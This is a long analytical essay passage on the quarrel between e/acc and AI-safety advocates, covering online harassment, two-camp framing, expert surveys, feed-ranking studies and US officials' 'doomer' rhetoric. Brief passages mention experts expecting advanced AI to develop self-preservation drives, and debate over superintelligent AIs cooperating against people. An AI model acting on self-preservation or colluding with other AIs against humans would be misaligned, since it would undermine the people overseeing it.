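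The argument fails at the third step. A hundred people may each be entitled to telephone a senator once, and the senator can hire somebody to answer. If the same hundred people telephone Priya at home, each is still making only one call, but she can't use her phone. The harm to her depends on the total number of calls, which no single caller chose. It would be unreasonable to expect every sender to check how many others had already replied. It is more reasonable to expect the one person who could foresee the volume of replies to consider it, and that is usually the person with 50,000 followers who quoted her.

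The conclusion is therefore partly right. People should be free to send these replies, and no sensible rule could ban the hundredth joke while allowing the first. But whether a large account should prompt such replies depends on its target. Quoting and ridiculing Wiener's claims about his bill is ordinary politics, but doing the same to a student with 300 followers is not, even if the words are identical.

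Ball himself opposed the regulation without hostility. After the veto, he wrote that the AI safety movement was, on the whole, "a long-term friend" of people who want technology to transform the world for the better, and he suggested breaking the bill into smaller pieces that both sides might accept.

### Attacks on e/acc and on AI executives

E/acc figures have been attacked too. Critics called them omnicidal, psychopathic and bonkers, and *Forbes* published Verdon's name against his wishes. In the discussion of the 20 screenshots, a commenter suspected that e/acc was "some sort of sock puppet op / astroturfing" (a fake grassroots campaign), because it had appeared very quickly and a couple of early accounts had vanished. Another commenter, who had been on Twitter at the time, thought it had grown naturally. Musk and Thayer later made almost the same accusation against Coxon's supporters,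 on fairly similar evidence.

As with the attacks on safety figures, the surviving evidence is mostly individual insults. There is no count of hostile replies to Jezos, but with tens of thousands of followers he must have received many.

The most serious incident in the wider quarrel happened offline on 10 April 2026, when somebody tried to firebomb Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that the police arrested a 20-year-old man, and that groups that protest against AI soon faced questions about him. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that an account in his name had published posts about AI and human extinction, and that supporters of the industry, including one at the White House, were blaming "doomers" for his alleged attack. Altman has never been an e/acc leader, but many people in e/acc would count him among the builders they want to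 defend.

According to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026), the suspect had apparently followed PauseAI, a campaign group whose moderators once warned him about an ambiguous message. PauseAI says it uses only peaceful methods such as petitions.

If ADL's idea of stochastic harassment makes Jezos partly responsible for replies he didn't write, because some follower was bound to write them, it might also make people who warn of extinction partly responsible for a stranger's petrol bomb attack. But the attack is much harder to predict, since hostile replies normally follow a mocking quote-post from a large account, whereas almost nobody who fears AI becomes violent. The content usually differs too. A quote-post singles out a person and shows the crowd where to find her, while most warnings about AI describe a danger and ask for a law. A post saying that a particular executive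 is about to murder everybody's children would be much closer to the quote-post, and its author should expect some of the same blame.

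## How many positions became two camps

After the attack on Sam Altman's house, some supporters of the AI industry blamed "doomers" in general, grouping people who sign petitions with a man accused of throwing a petrol bomb. This is a harsh example of camp framing, which presents a debate with many positions as a fight between two sides and treats each claim as a sign of which side the speaker is on.

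In camp framing, a person's answer to one question is supposed to reveal their answers to all the others. People can disagree without belonging to camps in this sense. If two doctors argue about whether a patient needs surgery, nobody would infer what either of them thinks about vaccines. People can also form alliances without belonging to the same camp, since allies share a goal and usually know that they differ about other things. Dean Ball and Andreessen's firm both wanted California's SB 1047 to fail, but Ball continued to call the AI safety movement a friend.

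In a March 2023 conversation with e/acc's founders, recorded in the informal transcript *grimes v. e/acc* (2023), Grimes complained that memes had reduced the argument to "doomers vs accelerationists nothing in between". At parties she kept meeting people who wanted researchers to understand what goes on inside AI models, a field known as interpretability. They apologised at length before saying so and insisted that they weren't doomers, because they expected listeners to treat a technical request as a sign of which side they were on. When Grimes herself called for AI companies to regulate themselves, people attacked her for wanting government regulation.

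By the end of that year, Zvi Mowshowitz was complaining that people on Twitter kept asking one another whether they were for acceleration or were doomers. He took the question as strong evidence that the person asking was a committed accelerationist, because he thought anyone else would have asked a better one. He may have been right, but he was also inferring which side strangers were on from a single sentence.

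Camps also affect what people know about their opponents. Someone who follows Jezos and nobody in AI safety will mostly see safety arguments in quote-posts that mock them.

### How views on AI actually vary

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, draw on research papers, journalism and social media posts to describe a dispute among people who all want AI to be developed responsibly. The two camps are "Ethics", whose stereotypical member cares about present harms such as biased hiring software, and "Alignment", whose stereotypical member cares about human extinction. They argue that these caricatured camps overlap, contain internal disagreements and leave out many people, including regulators, open-source developers, and supporters of e/acc and d/acc.

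They also list nine questions on which people differ, such as whether AI will soon do most paid work and whether freely available models are dangerous. Even if each question allowed only a yes or a no, there would be 512 possible combinations. People hold far fewer than that because some answers tend to go together, but describing the debate as two camps reduces the combinations to two.

Which two camps a person sees also depends on that person's own position. An ethicist worried about hiring software and a researcher worried about extinction are opponents in the quarrel Bristow and colleagues describe, but Andreessen put "tech ethics" and "existential risk" on the same list of enemies.

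Bristow and colleagues based their argument on existing writing and did not survey anyone. They withheld some references to protect individuals, so readers cannot easily check every example.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to measure where opponents disagree. They used language models to extract what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI from the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026. The models broke each argument into a conclusion and its premises, and sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values. Two models did every task separately and a third reconciled their answers. The researchers then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same topic and had the models look for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers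 settled everything else.

On existential risk, 82% of the 9,182 pairs compared really did contradict each other. Claims about causes made up about 40% of the root disagreements, forecasts 26%, current facts 19% and values only 11%. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, are near opposite extremes on AI risk, but both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They differ over whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

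Only 37% of the pairs on jobs and 26% of those on human relationships were contradictory. In most pairs on each topic, the optimist could have accepted the pessimist's conclusion without giving up their own.

This method cannot show how many camps there are, because it starts by sorting conclusions into optimistic and pessimistic. Podcast guests are also an unusual group, and speakers often leave their values unstated. The models inferred unstated premises, but any value they missed would not be counted. Still, if the opponents mostly disagree about causes and forecasts, it is usually a mistake to assume their values are incompatible.

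The best evidence for two camps is a survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), which found that their beliefs formed two clusters. Experts in one cluster saw AI as a tool that its makers can control, and tended to think we could simply switch off a system that misbehaved. Those in the other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation.

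But a cluster is much looser than a camp. Field linked two beliefs whenever their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. About 77% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements, even though on Twitter the first would mark someone as a doomer and the second as an accelerationist. Holding both views is sensible, just as someone can think that newspapers exaggerate the danger of flying and still want aircraft engineers to worry about crashes.

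Field emailed 1,090 people and about a tenth replied, so the percentages may not hold for AI experts in general, but the overlap does exist among those who answered.

### People who fit neither camp

Even bayeslord, who helped found e/acc, said in the conversation with Grimes that "there's nothing wrong with doing alignment work", praised Anthropic's interpretability research, and said that many people from Yudkowsky's circle were now doing important work. Bayeslord objected to people who used the language of safety to gain power, for instance by requiring a licence to use powerful chips. Jezos went further, saying e/acc was "probably more pro-alignment than a lot of the doomers", because he wanted AI to work and thought the doomers had given up.

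On the other side, Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, takes the danger of extinction seriously but has doubts about alignment. He thinks the main danger is the power that superhuman AI would give people, including the power to make terrible weapons, and that much alignment work speeds up progress towards such AI. So, contrary to what their camps would suggest, a founder of e/acc defends alignment research, while someone who fears extinction worries that it increases the danger.

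Vitalik Buterin tried to stay outside both camps. Fortune (2023) described his 10,000-word essay, "My techno-optimism", as a response to Andreessen's manifesto. Buterin agreed that most technology makes life better, but wanted people to choose which kinds to speed up. His "d/acc" favours technologies that help people protect themselves without concentrating power, such as software that is harder to hack. Unchained quotes his complaint that too many plans on both sides would give a small group "extreme and opaque power".

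At least for a while, people on both sides were willing to praise the essay. Andreessen recommended it, as did Rob Wiblin on the effective altruist side, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours.

By 2026, podcasters were presenting d/acc as a camp of its own. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* billed the conversation as "E/acc vs D/acc", a debate between "two competing visions for the future of AI". A debate between two guests will have two sides, and the programme included a segment on what their views had in common. But Buterin had offered d/acc as a way out of a two-sided quarrel, and now it was being presented as one side of a new one. The pairing also left out everyone who wants AI development to stop.

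Some people think that AI is a normal technology. They expect it to matter as electricity did, by spreading through the economy over decades and causing problems that ordinary laws and institutions can handle. Many AI sceptics think that AI works badly, but people who see it as a normal technology need not. They reject both Yudkowsky's fear of extinction and the founders' "technocapital singularity". Yudkowsky and Jezos both expect AI to transform everything, so they agree with each other about how powerful it will become and disagree with this group.

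The experts in Field's "tool" cluster come closest to this view. They compared AI to other software and, like accelerationists, wanted more advanced systems sooner. But they also tended to agree that AI that outperforms humans is "too far away to be worth worrying about", whereas e/acc expects the singularity.

### Whether the two-camp picture damaged the debate

Critics of camp framing can make a straightforward case that it did harm. Once people see a debate as a fight between two sides, they become more hostile, because someone who is mistaken now looks like an enemy. Hostile people read each other carelessly, so they miss what they have in common and the cruxes, the points on which a change of mind would change someone's conclusion. Everyone else, including voters and lawmakers, then gets a worse debate.

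The quarrel on LessWrong over whether Jezos would mind if AI replaced humanity seems to be a good example of this. One commenter thought Mowshowitz had got Jezos's position wrong despite writing about him at length. The commenter blamed "the tone of the debate" and said personal attacks had irritated both sides so much that discussion had stalled.

The first step is only partly true of this quarrel. Jezos had been insulting people, and Mowshowitz believed that Jezos's plans would probably kill everyone. Anyone who believes that has a reason to be angry without thinking about camps. Thinking in camps does more harm when anger at one person spreads to others who share his label. Mowshowitz partly resisted this by exempting most people who used the e/acc label.

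The founders' principles are ambiguous enough that even a patient and friendly reader could get them wrong, so if this was a misreading, hostility was not the only possible cause.

The quarrel better supports the claim about cruxes. If Mowshowitz was right, he and Jezos disagreed about values, and no discovery about AI could settle the matter. If Jezos's defenders were right, the two men disagreed about whether markets would keep AI harmless. People can investigate that because it is a claim about causes, the most common kind of root disagreement that Koçak and colleagues found on existential risk. But Yudkowsky had accepted Mowshowitz's reading and therefore doubted that there was much to debate. A commenter sensibly replied that a debate would be quite valuable if it established that the two sides agreed about outcomes.

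Jezos's debate with the safety advocate Connor Leahy provides a partial test, because it lasted about three hours. In *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*, Mowshowitz was pleasantly surprised. He thought he, Leahy and Jezos had "remarkably similar" models of how the world works, despite some consequential differences. He jokingly divided Jezos into several characters, including a reasonable one he would be happy to work with, a bolder one who kept switching to much stronger claims, and a caustic one who appeared on Twitter but not in the debate. Mowshowitz reports that the caustic one returned afterwards and accused Leahy of calling for violence. Mowshowitz thought Leahy had only been describing how governments enforce rules.

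A long conversation uncovered some common ground, which supports the idea that hostility had been hiding it. The conversation with Grimes went much the same way. Near the end, bayeslord was still struggling to find the real points of tension, and Grimes replied that "they're not real" and that the problem was communication. She exaggerated a little, because she had just argued for keeping powerful models out of most people's hands, while another speaker wanted companies to release them freely.

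In the post *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, a second viewer instead saw "tribal posturing via two people talking past each other", and said they took about two hours and forty minutes to reach the point. A commenter who shared Leahy's fears answered that Leahy had been right about everything and Jezos evasive. After some argument, the post's writer identified a crux. Leahy assumed that AI would improve so fast that people must slow down now, while the writer expected steadier progress, with plenty of time to stop later. LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree over nearly the same forecast.

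Bad temper caused some of the delay in reaching the crux of the debate, as Leahy ended up yelling that Jezos had no plan. But the writer mostly blamed Leahy's thought experiments, including one about a device that could destroy the universe, and Jezos's reluctance to answer hypothetical questions.

Opponents can also find a specific disagreement in public. After debating Yudkowsky in August 2023, the programmer George Hotz wrote in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023) that he was "so glad we reached an empirical point of disagreement". They disagreed about the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Yudkowsky thought that superintelligent AIs could manage to cooperate in it and Hotz thought they couldn't, though nobody could test this yet.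 The answer matters because AIs that can trust one another might combine against people, while AIs that can't might keep each other in check.

Some people in AI safety worried that their own side was becoming tribal too. A commenter on Mowshowitz's account of the debate described a "culture-war-like tribal conflict dynamic" with e/acc that was "slowly beginning to set in on our end as well". The commenter feared for the community's sanity and possibly for future AI policy, and suggested that members publicly correct bad arguments against e/acc as readily as bad arguments against themselves. Bristow and colleagues recommend something similar, and call a person who openly agrees with the other side, or disagrees with their own, a "surprising validator".

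The commenter's worry shows that a careful insider saw the problem at the time, but it doesn't show that policy suffered. That claim is the hardest to support, because a legislator who heard a distorted version of the debate might have voted the same way after hearing an accurate one.

Researchers had anticipated something like this before e/acc existed. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, lists politicisation among the ways people might fail to discuss extinction risks from AI properly. It warns that arguments on the subject could become "tightly linked with one or more political ideologies", and compares this to climate change, where people's beliefs closely follow their party.

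This warning was about what could happen "someday", and it did not quite fit the camps of 2023, which were not yet divided along party lines. An informal poll had found e/acc supporters split about evenly between left and right. A year later, Bristow and colleagues could still point to people on both the left and the right who took uncontrollable AI seriously, and to others on both sides who didn't. In 2026, Koçak and colleagues still described the danger as a future one, warning that disagreements about forecasts and causes "may harden into conflicts of identity and value".

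### The case for clear sides

A defender of e/acc could say that the debate needed two sides. For years, a small number of people had discussed AI risk in very long posts, and most engineers who disagreed did not bother to reply. In the founders' conversation with Andreessen, transcribed on diyhpl.us, bayeslord said that many people already held e/acc's beliefs but had no label for them. Jezos told Grimes that without a popular opposition, fear of AI would spread unchecked and governments would regulate too much. A contest between two sides is also easy to follow. A voter who learns only that some experts want to stop AI and others want to speed it up has still learned something, and can look up the details later.

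The defence is right that e/acc brought in people who had ignored the subject, and a position that nobody defends in public is unlikely to get a fair hearing. But bayeslord's account of how the founders did it weakens the claim that they made the dispute clearer. They were busy and did not want to write 50,000-word rebuttals, so they "minimized the legibility" of what they were doing and relied on sympathetic readers to understand. Bayeslord thought this had helped e/acc survive, because it gave critics less to attack. So newcomers could easily tell who the two sides were but had much more trouble finding out what e/acc believed, and Katja Grace was still having that trouble in 2026.

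People can also take clear sides on a question. It was clear who supported SB 1047 and who opposed it, and people could take either position without committing to a view about the fate of consciousness.

### What safety advocates contributed

In December 2023 Mowshowitz wrote that e/acc had become "a Waluigi" to effective altruism's Luigi. In Nintendo's Mario games, Waluigi is Luigi's spiteful opposite. Mowshowitz saw e/acc as an inverted copy of effective altruism, and he thought this explained much of e/acc's hostility and many of its positions. If he was right, we should expect e/acc supporters to reject whatever effective altruists say about AI, including the sensible parts.

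The founders' story gives Mowshowitz some support. Jezos recalled that EA was popular and "we decided to troll them a bit", and the name was part of the joke. But an inversion would reverse EA's central ideas, and e/acc kept several of them. A utilitarian effective altruist, who wants as much well-being as possible and doesn't care which species enjoys it, already has almost no special allegiance to biological life. Many people in both circles also expect minds to run on computers one day. A LessWrong user relayed the remark that the quarrel looked like "transhumanist infighting", which fits these shared beliefs better than Mowshowitz's model does.

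The Waluigi model also frames the debate as two camps, because it explains what e/acc supporters think by referring to their opponents. It does little to explain bayeslord's support for alignment research. Mowshowitz knew such models can work in both directions, since he added that the two main American parties are, to some extent, Waluigis to each other.

He urged people with moderate views to stop using the e/acc label and simply state their positions. This was good advice, though only his opponents would have had to give anything up, namely their name. Bristow and colleagues ask more of people in AI safety. They praise those who have told colleagues to stop talking about "p(doom)", a number that people on all sides have called subjective and alarmist. They also praise those who have criticised colleagues for dismissing harms short of extinction.

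Other critics in AI safety were less polite. One commenter on the Leahy debate disliked his "culture war-esque public persona", doubted that it would do any good, and thought that anyone serious about saving the world should work on their personality.

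## What tech Twitter came to reward

Many people believe that tech Twitter changed after 2022. On this account, users began to reward mockery and open loyalty more than caution or politeness, so e/acc's style spread to people who never used the label. People in AI safety who worried that their own side was becoming tribal were describing part of this perceived change. However, a feed can look ruder for reasons other than a change in norms.

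### Norms, fashions and ranking software

A social norm is an informal rule that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to approve of following it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) attributes this account to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri and points out that a widespread habit isn't necessarily a norm. Nearly everyone brushes their teeth in the morning, but they would keep doing it if their neighbours stopped. People who break a norm are often punished, and in *The Rules We Live By*, Bicchieri mentions penalties ranging from gossip to ostracism.

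People also follow a fashion because others do, but a fashion can exist without anyone disapproving of those who don't follow it. The "e/acc" label is only a fashion if nobody minds when Maya leaves it off her profile, but it is becoming a norm if her colleagues start asking what she is so afraid of.

Ranking software can make people seem ruder than they are. Suppose 100 people each post once a day and ten of the posts are insults. A reader who sees the posts in chronological order finds one insult in every ten. If the site starts ranking posts by predicted engagement and the insults do well, the same reader might find four in every ten. The reader could easily think that everyone has become ruder, though nobody has, and start writing more rudely too, which can turn an effect of the software into a norm.

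### Four claimed changes

Executives post jokes and insults under their own names. Andreessen posted about "wordcels" in February 2022, Vinod Khosla attacked the "religion of 'effective altruism'" in November 2023, and Musk called the reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation a "psy op" in September 2026. These examples don't show that executives do this more than they used to. Showing that would require counting their posts over several years. Andreessen's post predates e/acc by three months.

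The evidence is stronger that open scorn for caution increased. The New Atlantis recounts that technology leaders became subdued after the backlash of 2016. In 2017 Evan Spiegel, the head of Snapchat, gave a speech about Alexis de Tocqueville and the value of newspapers to democracy. Six years later Andreessen listed "tech ethics" among his enemies. But Asparouhova also recalls that when "disruption" was a buzzword, the industry was united in despising timidity, so the scorn had returned after a few quiet years. Not everyone shared it; the heads of three leading AI laboratories signed the extinction statement in May 2023.

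Publicly declaring a side is the clearest example of a norm. A norm differs from a fashion in that people expect disapproval for breaking it. The profile label alone might have been a fashion, but the party guests who apologised to Grimes in March 2023 before bringing up interpretability expected disapproval. That December, Zvi Mowshowitz complained about people demanding to know which side others were on, which also suggests a norm. Both reports are anecdotes, but they come from people with quite different sympathies.

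The evidence is weakest for the claim that safety advocates took up jokes and sharper language. Eliezer Yudkowsky accused his critics of "hysteria" in 2023, Mowshowitz compared e/acc to Waluigi that December, and a project for videos about AI's dangers took the name PLZDONTKILLUS. But Yudkowsky was blunt online long before e/acc existed. Timnit Gebru, who criticises the industry from a different direction, replied with scorn when the founders announced e/acc, too early to have learned that tone from the movement.

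### Why posts about opponents spread

Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. They counted words referring to each political side, including politicians' names and terms such as "leftist", and compared the counts with how often people shared the posts. Each extra word about the other side was associated with about 67% more sharing. Words about the writer's own side made no reliable difference, and each positive emotional word was associated with about 5% less sharing.

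The researchers counted mentions of opponents, which are not always hostile. One of the most shared posts in their data announced that President Trump had been impeached, which liberals would have shared as news. But Facebook reactions suggest that mockery was partly involved. On news outlets' posts, each additional word about the other side was associated with roughly two and a half to three times as many "haha" reactions. The study is correlational, so it can't show that the words caused the sharing.

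If users share such posts, writers may learn to produce more of them. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues tested this in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), using 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 Twitter users. They trained software to recognise moral outrage, then checked whether users expressed more of it after their outraged posts had drawn more likes and shares than usual. They estimated that a user who got ten likes or shares for an outraged post, instead of the usual five, would express 2–3% more outrage the next day.

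That is a very small effect. If outrage rises 2.5% each time likes double, likes would have to double 28 times, from five to more than a billion, before this effect alone doubled someone's outrage. But recent likes had more influence on users with shorter histories, perhaps because users with longer histories had already learned what worked. Beff Jezos went from about 20 followers to 50,000 in a couple of years, so likes might have had a larger effect on his account. Verdon said of his combative style that "you can't argue against the results", which also sounds like something a person would say after learning from likes.

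People can learn from a feed without receiving any likes. Brady and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 120 people, who scrolled through 12 tweets from an imaginary network and then chose which of two tweets to post. Participants whose feed contained nine outraged tweets were much more likely to choose the outraged tweet on their first turn, before anyone had rewarded them. In one experiment, people who had seen only neutral tweets also moved towards outrage over 30 turns, because it earned more likes. An engineer who joins tech Twitter and sees people mocking decels all day could learn to do the same from the feed itself or from the likes.

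But the engineer's feed is not a fair sample of what people post. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown each person and the ten latest from accounts that person followed. The ranked tweets were 0.47 standard deviations angrier than the latest ones (a standard deviation measures how much scores normally vary) and 0.24 more hostile to political opponents. They also left readers feeling slightly worse about the other side.

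Users preferred the political tweets in the plain feed to those the software chose. Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the tweets each person said they wanted to see. It was less hostile, but almost entirely because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. An e/acc supporter who complained about the tone of tech Twitter might likewise still want to see jokes about doomers.

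In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Americans installed a browser extension that reordered their X feeds for a week, in a study by Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). The extension moved hostile partisan posts down for some people and added more for others, while control groups saw their usual feeds. People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more ended up about 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare this to around three years of change in American partisan feeling. Seeing more hostile posts also made people angrier while scrolling, but that effect was gone by the final survey.

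Participants in the experiment also engaged more with political posts than with others, but no more with hostile political posts than with moderate ones, which complicates the idea that hostility increases engagement. This doesn't necessarily contradict Rathje and colleagues, who compared posts with different numbers of words about opponents and did not measure how hostile the posts were. Perhaps people share posts about their opponents because the subject interests them, and insults increase sharing less than the people writing them suppose.

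The effects of ranking can also outlast it. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. The ranked feed contained 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists. People who switched to it began following more conservative activists, and would have kept seeing their posts after switching back. Their views on several political issues became more conservative, but they grew no more hostile to the other party. Someone who found Beff Jezos through the ranked feed and followed him would likewise keep seeing his jokes in the chronological feed.

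Turning off the ranking may not have a predictable effect on how much people engage. In the simulations in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a chronological feed raised engagement in only about a third of the months.

### From party politics to a profession

None of these researchers studied arguments about AI. Most measured hostility between Democrats and Republicans, who have strong party loyalties and compete in regular elections. The link between sharing and words about opponents was also weaker for news outlets than for politicians. Each additional word went with a 41% increase in shares for news outlets and a 99% increase for politicians. If the link depends on openly partisan followers, it might be weaker still among programmers.

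The evidence on learning from likes is probably the most applicable to tech Twitter. Half the users Brady and colleagues studied had posted about Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court, and the other half about an airline passenger dragged off an overbooked plane. The second group was less political but responded to likes in much the same way, so people don't have to be partisan to learn that outrage is popular.

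E/acc also gave the software industry two named sides, which it had mostly lacked. In the political data, posts with general labels such as "right-wing" were shared even more than posts naming individual politicians. "Decel" and "doomer" are similar labels, so a post about decels may well spread further than one about a particular researcher's views on testing.

Attacks on the group may increase engagement with posts that express solidarity. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* examined partisan posts in July 2024, after a gunman tried to kill Trump and after Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race. Hostility to the other side was normally the main predictor of engagement, but expressions of solidarity became much more important after these shocks. e/acc had its own shock in December 2023, when *Forbes* unmasked Verdon. His following grew by about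 a third within weeks, which is consistent with people rallying round him, though the publicity alone might explain it.

Colleagues also have reasons for restraint that partisans lack. A Democrat in Oregon may never need anything from a Republican senator, but an engineer who mocks a safety researcher could later be interviewed by her for a job. Self-interest can also encourage mockery, if the engineer hopes to raise money from an investor who enjoys it.

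People on tech Twitter may overestimate how scornful everyone else is. Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they had felt when writing particular posts, then asked other people to judge the writers' outrage. The readers consistently overestimated it. Similar mistakes can keep an unpopular norm going. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a survey in which every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple but thought only half of other landlords would. Grimes's party guests may likewise have been apologising to people who agreed with them.

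### Grimes's warning and Verdon's executives

In the March 2023 Twitter Space, Grimes warned e/acc's founders that they were frightening people and encouraging campaigns for regulation. She also told them to be careful: "Powerful people are watching this." She was well placed to know, since she spent time with people on both sides, and she was not hostile to technology.

It's hard to tell whether Grimes was right about regulation. The signatories of that month's pause letter did not mention e/acc, and people who already feared AI had plenty of reasons to lobby without reading Jezos. His tone may still have made some of them lobby harder. Grimes said she was seeing this happen, but she named no organisation that had changed its plans.

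Her warning also shows why an older norm of politeness was hard to enforce. The founders heard her out, but ignoring her risked only the disapproval of one sympathetic musician, while a good joke about doomers could bring thousands of likes the same evening. Andreessen published his list of enemies seven months after her warning.

Verdon agreed with Grimes that powerful people were watching, but he thought this was good. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that many executives at AI companies "really cared what our community thought" about any move they might make. He said this while explaining why he had valued his pseudonym, and he did not name any executives or decisions.

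Some executives, including Altman and Musk, were certainly paying attention. But people can enjoy an account without worrying about what its author thinks, and both men still signed public warnings about AI. Many of the other prominent people who showed sympathy were investors or ran ordinary software companies. Dario Amodei's anger in 2025 at being called a doomer is better evidence that an AI executive cared about this kind of talk, but he kept proposing rules for companies like his own.

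Verdon's claim could plausibly be partly true. AI companies compete fiercely for engineers, many of whom read tech Twitter, so an executive might soften an announcement to avoid looking timid to recruits. Verdon may also have received private messages that he couldn't quote. To establish influence, though, he would need to point to a decision that somebody changed. The public record shows that some executives paid attention to his community, but not that it had power over them.

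### How much of this was e/acc

Musk completed his purchase of Twitter in October 2022, five months after e/acc's announcement, so his ownership can't explain why its founders adopted their manner. It could have helped that manner spread. Verdon credits him with restoring free speech to the site. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) compared ranked and chronological versions of real users' feeds before Twitter became X, and found that ranking concentrated attention on fewer accounts, above all Musk's. If people learn how to behave from the posts they see most, many will learn from Musk's memes and insults.

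It is less clear that Musk made the ranking itself more hostile. Milli and colleagues measured it only after he took over, so they can't say whether it was milder before. Gauthier and colleagues found that it favoured conservative posts in 2023, but they also cite research that found a similar tilt after Twitter introduced ranking in 2016. Rathje and colleagues used posts from before 2021 and mention that Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, was already worried about "dunking", or mocking one's enemies for an audience.

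Ranking may not be necessary. The blogger ncase summarises a simulation by Larooij and Törnberg in which language models played the users of a social network and formed like-minded groups even with a chronological feed. ncase warns that the models might have been reproducing descriptions of social media from their training data. But 4chan and early Tumblr had no ranked feeds either, and both produced plenty of extremism. ncase suspects that features like the quote-post, which Twitter had long before e/acc, are to blame.

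Peter Thiel was backing anti-establishment Republicans such as J. D. Vance in 2022, and several investors supported Trump in 2024. This political turn in tech would have made contempt for regulators more acceptable among their admirers. But an informal poll had found e/acc's early supporters evenly split between left and right, so party loyalty doesn't explain well how the style caught on in 2023.

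Comparing tech Twitter with another profession would help separate these causes. Economists also argue on Twitter, under the same owner and with the same ranking and quote-posts, but they had no e/acc. If their posts became equally scornful between 2022 and 2024, the movement probably made little difference to tech Twitter's tone.

For now, the timing offers the best clues to e/acc's influence. Executives' insults and dunking are older than e/acc, and scorn for caution dates back at least to the days of "disruption", so the movement can at most have encouraged them. It is more likely to be responsible for the habit of declaring a side. Its founders supplied a label that people could add after their names, and spent a year telling engineers that the people worried about AI were their opponents. Guests at Grimes's party were already apologising for sounding like doomers in March 2023, before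 Andreessen's manifesto and well before the investors' turn to Trump. They had probably learned to apologise from the quarrel over AI, which e/acc had done much to intensify.

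## "Doomer" in official speech, 2025 to 2026

By 2026, US officials were publicly calling people doomers and attacking effective altruism by name, much as e/acc's founders had done since 2022. The officials seem to have learned this from e/acc, though they may dislike the same people for different reasons.

Officials' use of the same words as e/acc would be some evidence of influence if the movement had invented those words or made them popular. "Decel" would be a good test, but "doomer" is a poor one because it is much older than the movement. Attacks on the same target would be stronger evidence if the target was so obscure that officials were unlikely to pick it on their own. The、strongest evidence would be people who link the two groups, such as an adviser who had moved from e/acc's circle into the White House and wrote the posts.

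### Sacks against Anthropic

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and co-host of the podcast *All-In*, became Trump's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency. On 14 October 2025 he wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that he also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Regulatory capture usually means an industry gains control of the officials who are supposed to regulate it, but Sacks was accusing Anthropic of scaring people into passing laws that would suit the company. Verdon had made much the same complaint about large AI companies in 2023.

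Sacks was responding to "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", an essay shared by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, but he addressed only the fear. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reports that Clark described being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quotes his description of AI as "a real and mysterious creature", which people would have to understand before they could tame it. Clark wanted AI companies to be open about what they were building.

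The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas. A week later, Dario Amodei published a longer statement about "inaccurate claims". He said he strongly agreed with Vice President JD Vance that people should make the most of helpful uses of AI and limit harmful ones.

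Sacks was right that Anthropic supported state laws. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, notes that the company had opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation and was the only major laboratory to back SB 53, a Californian transparency law. But SB 53 applies mainly to leading laboratories such as Anthropic, so it is poorly suited to crushing start-ups. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called the accusation "a convenient line for the accelerationists". It lets them dismiss safety concerns as a commercial tactic without examining whether AI is safe.

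That same month Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, complained of an "AI safety industrial complex", a phrase modeled on President Eisenhower's "military-industrial complex". Sacks had been using a clumsier version, "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex", since at least the debate in Congress over the ten-year plan, according to the LessWrong post *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode*. In November he used a shorter, ruder version, "Doomer Industrial Complex".

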